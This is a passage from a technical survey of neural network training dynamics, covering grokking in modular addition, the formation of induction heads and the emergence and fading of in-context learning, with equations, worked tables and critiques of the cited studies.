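The first term on the right contains the sum that the network needs, shifted by 2φ. The neuron's output weights must have the same shift for the neuron to favour the right answer, and in the trained networks their shift is close to 2φ. The main proofs by He and colleagues about the competition apply to neurons that square their input and are trained from small weights in infinitely small steps. Their experiments used ReLU neurons, mostly trained on every pair of numbers modulo 23, and showed the same pattern.

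When trained on only some of the pairs, the network memorised them through a disturbed version of the same competition. Weight decay then removed the leftover noise and refined the waves in two further stages. If this account is right, some of the general structure begins to form during memorisation, so dividing the network into a memorising circuit and a general circuit is a simplification.

The analysis by He and colleagues describes the weights as waves from the start, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data. Adding 1 to a moves the answer one place round the circle, whatever b is. In the full table, each value of a therefore links b to the answer by a shift of a fixed number of places. Shifting a wave does not change its frequency, so while the weights are small, updates driven by these statistics do not mix frequencies.

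Each frequency in a neuron has three amplitudes, one for each input and one for the output. In the simplest case, where all three are equal to x and their waves are aligned, Wang and colleagues' equations reduce to:

rate of change of x = Cx² − λx

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, and C depends on the data and the type of neuron. A frequency grows only if it starts above λ/C. The squared term also makes a small early lead decisive, as in this invented example with C = 1 and λ = 0.1.

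| Frequency | Start | Time 5 | Time 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.57 | 32 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The value 32 only means that the first frequency has grown beyond the range where the equation holds. The proof covers this early stage for clean, complete data. A further theorem bounds the average error from training on a random sample with some wrong labels.

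In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were each dominated by one frequency. The team trained networks on 80 per cent of the pairs and assigned random labels to a tenth of those. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label and got none of the test pairs right. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and generalised. At 0.0005 it generalised and ignored the wrong labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. These results fit the idea of a threshold that weak frequencies must cross. The failure without weight decay is weaker evidence for a threshold, because Softmax Collapse could also prevent a network from generalising.

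### Learning while the training loss stays flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, ask whether a network can start to generalise while its training loss stays nearly constant and well above zero. They trained 20 ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using 80 per cent of the pairs (a, b). Each update had a fixed length, so the weights kept moving even when the gradient was small. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a period chosen before these runs began, the training loss stayed close to 1.5, varying by less than 8 per cent, and every training answer remained correct. Over the same period, test accuracy rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent, and the share of variation in the hidden activations that depended only on a + b rose from about 2 to 12 per cent.

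A loss of 1.5 is far too high for Softmax Collapse to occur, so rounding cannot explain the delay in these networks. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations at successive checkpoints, using only the training pairs. This new layer reached 90 per cent test accuracy by step 6,500, while the network's own output layer did not reach that accuracy until step 9,631 or later. The hidden activations could therefore support a general solution well before the network's outputs reflected one.

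They prove that such a flat period can occur in two cases, both with specially constructed starting weights. In the first, the modulus is a prime of at least 101 and the training set is a structured selection of just under half the pairs. For a modulus of 101, the theorem needs more than 500,000 hidden neurons. Some of these perform the addition from the start, while others cause errors on unseen pairs. As weight decay shrinks the neurons that cause errors, test accuracy rises from zero to 100 per cent. The second theorem covers a random 80 per cent of the pairs for sufficiently large primes, and allows the training loss to stay near any chosen positive level, however small. Here too, the starting features can already represent every function of the two inputs. The theorems therefore explain how a general solution can be present while hidden, but not how it forms.

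Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also do not prove that training from ordinary random weights ever reaches these constructed states. In their experiments, networks with three to five hidden layers passed a preset test for the same behaviour in 117 of 120 runs modulo 31, but the settings did not transfer to other cases without retuning. When the researchers trained the hidden layers with ordinary gradients scaled to a fixed length, the networks still generalised, but the training loss fell at the same time.

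## Induction heads and the sudden start of in-context learning

Researchers chose modular addition for its simplicity, but ordinary language models also change suddenly. During a short period early in training, they become much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. The leading explanation is that induction heads form during this period.

### How two heads continue a sequence

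An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at that position and each earlier one. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, so in the sequence A B C A B, it records B at the position of C. At the final B, an induction head in a later layer uses the current token as its query and takes its keys from these records. This query matches the key at C, so the head copies C, which raises C's logit.

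A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the keys in its only layer carry no information about the preceding token.

The rule works for any tokens, unlike a memorised table of common word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. Different mechanisms can meet this definition. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another one, in which the first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the second head attends to the next position.

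### The change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, ranging from one layer to 40 layers with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much easier tokens become to predict later in a text:

in-context learning score = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

In models with at least two layers, this score was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed. A score of 0.4 means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. The final score was about the same in small and large models, but one-layer models never came close to it. In the large models, the change happened within the first 1 or 2 per cent of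 training.

Induction heads formed over the same period. The training loss also showed a small bump, where it briefly fell more steeply. An improvement in a single skill such as arithmetic would barely affect a loss averaged over so many tokens, so the bump suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions.

Some individual predictions got worse even as others improved. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" once it had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Both changes would occur if the models had started copying whatever followed the same word earlier in the text.

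The jump did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and some of the small models showed the same jump when Olsson and colleagues trained them on different data. But the largest models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. The models may also have learned at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context. The mechanism could also change while the score stays constant. Predictions at the 50th token continue to improve, so the model has to improve at the 500th as well to keep the score constant, and it may do this with components that form later.

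### Moving the change and removing the heads

To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues made induction easier to learn. In what they call the smeared-key architecture, each head can mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. If s is 0.1, nine-tenths of the key at C in the sequence A B C A B comes from B. A query for B then matches the key at C directly, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head.

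With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier. This is better evidence than matching timing, because the researchers predicted the effect of an intervention. However, smeared keys could also help other computations that depend on neighbouring tokens. The result suggests that induction is enough to greatly improve in-context learning, but larger models may also use other mechanisms.

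Ablation gave the strongest results. In small transformers without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the jump to the end of training. This result is fairly simple to interpret because in-context learning in these models must come from the combined contributions of the attention heads. In models with MLP blocks, it could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, so the effect of removing a head is less clear. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

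They graded their own evidence for the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys shift the ability | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing heads reduces the ability | Strong | Medium | None |

The "medium" rating for the timing evidence in full-scale models seems generous, given the few checkpoints and the plausible alternative. Olsson and colleagues also give examples of induction heads in these models that do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped with an invented labelling task, where a month followed by an animal, for instance, was always labelled 0. On a range of similar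 problems, it gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads have a broader role, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning comes from them.

### Why the heads form abruptly

Singh and colleagues looked for the cause of the jump in a much smaller setting. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP blocks on sequences containing two images, each followed by a label, and then another image of the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the label of the matching image. The labels were random in each sequence, so memorising which label belonged to which image was useless.

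With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The network's accuracy first levelled off at 50 per cent, where it could narrow the answer to the two labels in the sequence but couldn't choose between them. Its accuracy then rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

To find out which computations were holding the network back, the researchers clamped some of them in finished form from the first step. They did this for a network that used only one second-layer head:

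| Computation supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the previous-token head does | A drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the right label to attend to | Smooth decline |
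| The previous-token head and copying | Close to a smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact. One carries information forward from the previous token, another matches the query to the right key, and the last copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers focused on the first two and often assumed copying was easy.

Their toy model shows why such parts produce a plateau followed by a jump. In it, three numbers must multiply to 1, and each grows slowly until the others have grown. The table gives the solution when every learned number starts at 0.1. In the last two columns, the supplied numbers are fixed at 1.

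| Time | Each number, all three learning | Product, all three learning | Product, one supplied | Product, two supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By time 5, each number has doubled, but their product is still below 1 per cent of its target. Between times 8 and 10, the product rises from 0.11 to 0.91. The same equation holds throughout, and as each number grows, the others grow faster.

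Plateaus get longer as the number of interacting parts increases. If all three numbers move from 0 to a small value ε, the loss falls by only about ε³, whereas with two numbers it would fall by about ε². At ε = 0.1, the improvement is about 0.001 with three numbers and 0.01 with two. The gradient is therefore very small at the start of training.

The parts are gradual only in a limited sense, because each of the three numbers also accelerates when all three are trained together. Singh and colleagues found the same in their transformer. They supplied perfect matching at each checkpoint of an ordinary run and measured how well the network copied, and this progress measure jumped. When they instead supplied perfect matching throughout training, copying improved smoothly. A jump in a progress measure therefore doesn't show that the component it tracks develops abruptly by itself, since other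 components may have slowed its development.

The product also explains why different changes to the data can cause similar delays, because a delay in any one factor delays the whole. Clamping had shown that adding image classes slows matching and adding labels slows copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the slowed step has to be more precise. When they supplied only the previous-token computation, both changes delayed learning, so they could not separate the two effects in that experiment. The results held for most of five sets of starting weights, although networks sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

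Singh and colleagues speculate that a language model with a larger vocabulary might also form induction heads later, because it would have more tokens to copy. This is a large extrapolation, since their experiment used no text. In language models, the copying and matching steps may depend on MLP blocks and many more heads, so the three subcircuits may not determine when induction heads form.

### Training data that speeds up the heads

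Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied the timing in language models by changing what they read. They used the four smallest Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 160 million parameters. For each training sample z, they estimated its influence on a head:

influence of z = −(gradient of the loss on z)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of f)

Here f measures how strongly the head promotes the token that an induction head should copy, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients and H cover only the head's own parameters. The formula estimates how f would change if training gave slightly more weight to z, without retraining the model for every sample.

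Such estimates can be wrong, so Chen and colleagues checked them by retraining the models over the period when the heads form. They removed or duplicated the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total. Removing these samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads, which have their own influential samples, responded in the same way.

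Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, including computer code, mathematical markup and strings of apparent rubbish. Chen and colleagues had a language model identify patterns in the top 2,000 samples from the 14-million-parameter model and write programs to generate similar text. They added this synthetic text to the training data of all four models and measured the induction score at the end of the retraining period:

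| Parameters | Ordinary data | With synthetic text | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

These gains measure how far the heads had developed by a particular step, not their final strength. After the removals and duplications, the models ended up with similar induction scores, so the data mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

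Influential samples were spread evenly through training, which suggests that the jump did not begin because the model came across some unusually useful text. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training. The replacements worked whichever part of training they came from, and outperformed random ones by more than three standard errors. The induction score continued to rise even when they ignored 95 per cent of the samples from those steps. At 2.1 million tokens per step, those steps came about 3 billion tokens into training, within the range where Olsson and colleagues had found the jump in their own models.

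This fits the product model, in which a jump doesn't require a sudden change in the data. Chen and colleagues describe the process as steady accumulation up to a threshold. Their experiments support steady accumulation more directly than the threshold, because the researchers didn't test whether any particular amount of repetition sets off the jump.

In-context learning changed along with the heads. Removing influential samples made the models worse at using a long context on a standard set of Wikipedia text, and duplicating the samples made them better. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The experiment does show that the samples affect in-context learning, but repetitive text could also train other components that use context. The random controls rule out the amount of data as the explanation, but not its repetitiveness.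 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause remains possible.

### Other heads and few-shot tasks

In their studies of language models, Olsson, Chen and their colleagues mainly measure in-context learning by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Many researchers use the term more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which a model performs a new task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt.

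To support their conclusion, Chen and colleagues cite *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, in which Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads from two large models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and found that few-shot performance fell. In Llama-3-8B, only about 3 per cent of heads scored 0.3 or higher for showing the attention pattern of an induction head, although a few scored up to 0.98.

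Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that such ablations attribute the effects of other heads to induction heads. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To score a head as a function-vector head, they averaged its output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, such as matching countries with their capitals. They then inserted that average into a prompt that paired the capitals with the wrong countries. The head scored highly if this made the model more likely to name the right capital for a new country.

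Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and found no overlap in seven of the models and 5 to 15 per cent overlap in the others. But in most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90 per cent of all heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove some that carry information about the task.

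They dealt with this by removing one kind of head while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other kind. They then tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

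The results differed for the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss advantage of late tokens over early ones more than removing function-vector heads did, although this difference shrank as models got larger. Both findings can be right, because induction heads help a model predict text that repeats earlier parts of the context, while few-shot tasks in larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads.

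The objection leaves the explanation of the early jump mostly intact. Olsson and colleagues had said that their evidence was stronger for the transition than for the end of training, and Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations only on finished models. But the objection does undermine the inference that, because induction heads appear when the loss on late tokens improves, they must also drive few-shot learning in a large finished model.

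Studies still disagree about small models. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models below about 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the loss measure no more than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues saw large effects in their small models, and Chen and colleagues saw the loss measure change along with the induction heads in Pythia models of 160 million parameters or fewer. Differences in ablation methods and models may explain part of the conflict. Other heads may also have compensated for the removed ones in the fully trained models, as they did in Singh and colleagues' network. In that network, the strongest induction head reached 98 per cent accuracy alone, and the remaining heads reached the same accuracy without it.

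Induction heads and function-vector heads may also be connected through training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads first behaved as induction heads, then lost that behaviour as their function-vector scores rose. They never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Tracking scores through an ordinary training run cannot confirm this, because the same order would appear if induction were just quicker to learn. A better test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still appear.

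## In-context learning that appears and then fades

A network that has learned to use its context may later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task that could be solved from examples in the input or from memory. The networks first relied on the examples and then gradually switched to memory, while the training loss continued to fall. Researchers later traced the switch in a two-layer network to its first layer, and found that the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning also helps it form.

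### From examples to memory

The task uses images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contains eight labelled images, then a query image for the network to label. Three of the eight belong to the query's class, so the network can find a match and copy its label. But each class keeps the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its parameters, a strategy known as in-weights learning. To see which strategy a network used, the researchers tested it on sequences that labelled two classes 0 and 1 at random. Stored labels don't help on these sequences, so a network can score above 50 per cent only through in-context learning.

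In a 12-layer transformer trained on 1,600 classes, accuracy on this test rose and then declined. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because training stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. They saw the same pattern when they replaced the images with token vectors from Llama language models, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a similar rise and slow decline in a different classification task. None of these experiments tested a full language model.

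Adding layers made no consistent difference. Training on more classes raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline, perhaps because each class then appeared less often. The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights much as weight decay does. At a suitable strength, it prevented any decline during the training period, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than storing the labels does. Without regularisation, these networks shifted from a general solution to memorised answers, which is the reverse of grokking.

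The 2023 experiments also suggested that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. In networks with a wider residual stream, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. Extra width did not consistently help networks trained on data that required in-context learning, so it probably reduced competition rather than improving in-context learning directly. This evidence does not show which computation the network lost.

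### A test with the labels swapped

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyse in detail. It has two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. They trained it on 12,800 classes with 20 images each. Each sequence contains two labelled images and a query, and one of the labelled images always belongs to the query's class.

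They found that the network ended up using stored knowledge of which label belongs to the query, but only to choose between the two labels in the context, so this was not pure in-weights learning. They call it context-constrained in-weights learning, or constrained recall for short.

Four kinds of test sequence distinguish the possible strategies. In this example, class X had label 24 during training and class Y had label 25. The query is always an image of X, and V and W are unrelated classes.

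| Test | Labelled images in the context | In-context learning | Constrained recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | Guesses |
| Right label, wrong image | V is 24, W is 31 | Guesses | 24 |
| Neither label nor image | V is 30, W is 31 | Guesses | Guesses |
| Flipped labels | X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 | 24 |

In the third test, a network could answer 24 only by pure in-weights learning. At the end of a very long run, accuracy on that test was 0.08 per cent, compared with 0.008 per cent for random guessing among all the labels.

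The flipped labels are the most informative test because the two strategies give opposite answers on them. A network that always follows the context scores 100 per cent, and one that always follows its stored labels scores zero. A network can contain working versions of both strategies, and the other tests could detect both without showing which one determines its output. Both were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences. Over that period, accuracy on flipped labels fell from its peak through 50 per cent, and it eventually reached zero.

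### What changes inside the network

At the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the query to the label that the query's class had during training, regardless of which image is now next to that label. They then copy the label to the output. When the researchers forced a head to attend more to one label, the head favoured that label proportionally more.

The first layer matters almost entirely through the second. Singh and colleagues removed its contributions one route at a time and measured accuracy on the test with the right label beside the wrong image, where guessing between the two labels scores 50 per cent:

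| First-layer contribution removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Direct contribution to the output | 98.5% |
| Input to the second layer's values | 59.3% |
| Input to the second layer's keys | 57.5% |
| Input to the second layer's queries | 95.4% |

The second layer needs the first layer both to find the right label, through the keys, and to copy it, through the values, which are what a head copies from the positions it attends to. This is surprising because a one-layer transformer can learn constrained recall without an earlier layer. Induction heads do need information from an earlier layer, so the dependence suggested that the two strategies share parts.

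To test this, the researchers swapped halves of the network between checkpoints of the same run. They first gave every checkpoint the second layer and output weights from the end of training. For checkpoints after the initial jump in accuracy, the hybrid networks behaved almost exactly like the originals, including the same rise and fall of in-context learning. So a second layer from a network that relied on constrained recall could support in-context learning when combined with a first layer from earlier in training.

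They then did the reverse, fixing the embedding and first layer at one checkpoint and taking the rest of the network from later ones. The behaviour stayed as it had been at that checkpoint. Together, the swaps show that the switch depends on changes in the embedding, the first layer or both. The attention patterns suggest that the first-layer heads are responsible. Early in training, some of these heads attend from a label to the image just before it, as in an ordinary induction circuit, but later they attend from the label to itself.

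This change would let the second layer keep working the same way. While in-context learning dominates, the label's position carries information about the neighbouring image, which the second-layer heads match against the query. Once the first-layer heads attend to the label itself, they may instead supply a typical representation of the label's class, which the second layer can also match against the query. Singh and colleagues believe this happens, but say it is hard to verify directly.

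The explanation is also incomplete because the experiments attribute the switch to a layer without showing how much each head contributes. The second-layer heads have similar attention patterns on average, but they can differ a good deal on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improves its accuracy when it acts alone but often makes the whole network worse, so the heads' contributions don't simply add up.

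### How constrained recall first helps and then displaces

It is puzzling that in-context learning forms at all if constrained recall eventually replaces it. The researchers trained a network on sequences that each assigned new labels to the classes, so that only in-context learning could solve the task. The network got stuck on a long plateau, even though no other strategy could interfere. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary training run and held them fixed.

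Those weights might have retained something from the period when the ordinary network used in-context learning, so the researchers trained another network on data that permitted constrained recall but not in-context learning. They took its second layer at various checkpoints. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still enabled a new network to learn in context. Earlier layers did not, presumably because they had not learned enough. Later layers did not either, probably because they had become too specialised. Learning constrained recall can thus build a part that in-context learning needs.

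Timing also determines whether in-context learning appears at all. When Singh and colleagues took early checkpoints from the recall-only run and trained them on the ordinary data, in-context learning appeared and then faded. Later checkpoints never acquired it. A partly formed recall strategy therefore helps in-context learning, but a fully formed one prevents it. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

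Two more interventions ruled out simpler explanations. In-context learning was not a necessary step towards constrained recall, which developed much as usual when the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. Nor did in-context learning depend on the starting weights happening to contain most of an in-context circuit. The researchers identified the three first-layer heads that it relied on, and retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later, using other heads.

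### A toy model of the race

Singh and colleagues summarised these results in a model with four quantities to learn. It extends their earlier toy model of induction heads, in which three quantities had to multiply to a target. Here a, b and c make up in-context learning, while d, b and c make up constrained recall. With single numbers in place of vectors, and every target equal to 1, the loss is:

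loss = (L₁ + μ) × L₂ + αa²d²

L₁ = (1 − abc)², the loss of in-context learning

L₂ = (1 − dbc)², the loss of constrained recall

In the full model, a, b, c and d are vectors. Each product becomes an array of all the products of their entries, and the squares become scaled sums over that array. The researchers set both μ and α to 0.1. The table gives the loss in the single-number version once the network has learned the shared parts, so that b and c equal 1.

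| What the network has learned | a | d | L₁ | L₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Constrained recall only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the two losses are multiplied, learning either strategy removes most of the total loss. The numbers b and c represent the shared second layer. The gradients for a and d both contain the factor bc, so neither a nor d can grow quickly until the shared layer has formed, and progress on one strategy makes the other easier to learn.

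The model learns the two strategies at different speeds because the vectors have different numbers of entries. In the simulation, a, b and c have 20 entries each and d has 160, so d takes longer to learn and in-context learning appears first.

The competition term, αa²d², penalises having both strategies at once. It represents a conflict in the first layer, where a head that attends entirely to a label's neighbour cannot also attend to the label itself.

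Finally, μ determines which strategy the model ends up using. Once in-context learning has formed, the loss is still 0.1, and only constrained recall can bring it to zero. The gradient therefore continues to increase d, although at d = 0 it is only one-eleventh as strong as it would be if neither strategy had formed. As d grows, the competition term drives a back towards zero, and in-context learning disappears.

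The researchers based all four features of the model on what they had seen in the network, so it is not very surprising that the model reproduces the rise and fall. The model also showed an effect they had not designed, in which constrained recall got slightly worse just as in-context learning was nearly complete, then improved again. When they rechecked the real network, its loss on the constrained recall test showed a similar setback.

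They say they do not fully understand this dip, but speculate that competition from in-context learning briefly reverses the progress of constrained recall. The formula is consistent with this: as L₁ falls, the pull on d weakens, and as a grows, the competition term opposes it more strongly. But nobody has tested whether this causes the dip in the transformer.

### Making in-context learning last

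A better test of the model is its prediction that the slower strategy will not replace in-context learning when μ = 0, because in-context learning then brings the loss to zero by itself. To test this in a real network, Singh and colleagues had to guess what put in-context learning at a disadvantage. Their guess was that it has to match the query with a different image of the same character, whereas constrained recall matches the query with a label that never varies. They therefore made the matching image in the training contexts identical to the query. Each class still had 20 images, so storing the labels was as hard as before.

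In-context learning then persisted, with accuracy on flipped labels approaching 100 per cent. The change also worked in 12-layer transformers like those from 2023, where in-context learning showed no sign of declining. This comparison is less complete, because in-context learning had not fully faded by the end of the run in the 12-layer transformers without the change.

This prediction was successful, although the toy model did not specify which property of the data corresponds to μ. "Persisted" here means only that the behaviour lasted until the researchers stopped training. When they added MLP blocks to the two-layer network and used five images per class, in-context learning faded and later returned, so a strategy that seems final may still change with further training.

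### Different circuits in other tasks

Such switches do not always involve a shared second layer. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers with MLP blocks on sequences from K Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A network can generalise by counting how often each state has followed the current one so far. It can also memorise the K chains, identify which one produced the sequence, and use that chain's stored probabilities.

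The networks memorised when there were few chains and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalised first and then switched to memorising. In both circuits, the first layer attends to the previous state. The second layer acts as an induction head in the generalising circuit, while in the memorising circuit it averages information from the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the chain. When the researchers patched the summary from one chain's sequence into another's, the network's predictions followed the first chain.

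Here the second layer changes its function while the first continues to supply information about the previous state, the reverse of what happened in the image task. Networks began to generalise only above about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues doubled this threshold by slowing the learning of previous-state attention, and raised it tenfold by giving the last MLP block the identity of the chain. These interventions show that which strategy forms first depends on how fast each is learned, but they don't test why generalisation later fades.

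*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) comes closer to a term-by-term account of the weights. In a two-layer network with one head per layer, the weights can be written as a sum of interpretable directions. Learning was concentrated in four of these directions, three for in-context learning and one for memorised pairs of tokens.

### Predicting the switch from loss and complexity

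Researchers can also predict the switch without identifying any components. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares a transformer's outputs with those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor, M, assumes that every sequence comes from one of the training tasks. The generalising predictor, G, allows for any task that the data-generating process could produce. If the tasks are urns containing different mixtures of coloured balls, M infers which of the training urns the balls came from, while G estimates the mixture mainly by counting the balls of each colour.

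Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted average, where P is the weight on memorising:

output = P × M + (1 − P) × G

log(P / (1 − P)) = γNᵖΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower M's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex M is, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and raising the compressed sizes to a fitted power. The constants γ and p control how fast evidence for M accumulates, with p between 0 and 1.

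Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows with training until memorising dominates. Suppose, with invented values, that γΔL is 0.02, p is 0.5 and ΔK is 4. The weight on memorising is then 12 per cent after 10,000 steps, 50 per cent after 40,000 and 88 per cent after 90,000. If the extra complexity doubles to 8, the weight reaches 50 per cent after 160,000 steps instead of 40,000.

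For each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only γ, p and the power applied to the compressed sizes, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. Across 72 variations of the tasks and networks, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the linear regression outputs and matched 92 per cent of the classification answers. It also correctly predicted that the time to the switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of training tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also attributes the switch to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, but measures complexity differently.

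This is impressive for so few fitted numbers, but the formula doesn't predict that in-context learning forms faster when constrained recall is also available. It applies only once M and G fit the network better than simpler predictors do, so it leaves out the initial plateau where that help matters. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of capacity. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider MLP blocks led to more memorising, whereas in the 2023 experiments a wider residual stream preserved in-context learning. This is likely because MLP blocks store memorised answers while both strategies share the residual stream, but supporting that explanation requires examining the network's components.

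The accounts also differ on whether the network must eventually switch from generalising to memorising. In the formula, it generalises indefinitely only if memorising does not give a lower loss. Gibson and colleagues propose a limit on how many chains the network can store, beyond which it would never switch. They infer this limit from how much longer the network generalises as K increases, and longer training runs could still prove them wrong.

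### Fading without competing circuits

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, derive the rise and fall in models that cannot form new circuits at all. Their models learn only how to weight a fixed set of features. Each task is a hidden vector of d numbers, and the model sees L noisy examples of how the vector turns inputs into outputs. To leading order, the model's average estimate of the hidden vector is:

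estimate ≈ m + [L / (L + d + 1)] × (true vector − m) + higher terms

Here m is the average of the training vectors. The model learns these terms from left to right as it receives more data. At first it gives the average answer for every task. The second term lets it handle new tasks. With 16 examples and 8 dimensions, the estimate then moves 64 per cent of the way from the average to the true vector. The higher terms depend on finer statistics of the particular training tasks, and move the estimate towards the nearest memorised one. In-context learning is therefore incomplete memorising, and fades when the model learns the remaining terms.

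Turnbull and Simon tested this idea in 12-layer transformers, which can learn new features. They kept the number of training tasks at 256 but changed the distribution of the hidden vectors to remove the statistic behind the first harmful term. The networks then generalised throughout training. When they reduced the statistic without removing it, memorising began later than usual. The finer statistics of the tasks therefore affect when memorising begins, even when the number of tasks is fixed.

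The derivation shows that in-context learning can fade without competition between circuits, but it covers only linear regression. It therefore doesn't rule out competition in the image task, where swapping layers and holding them fixed during training gave direct evidence of both shared and conflicting parts.

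## A dip below chance in choosing between two names

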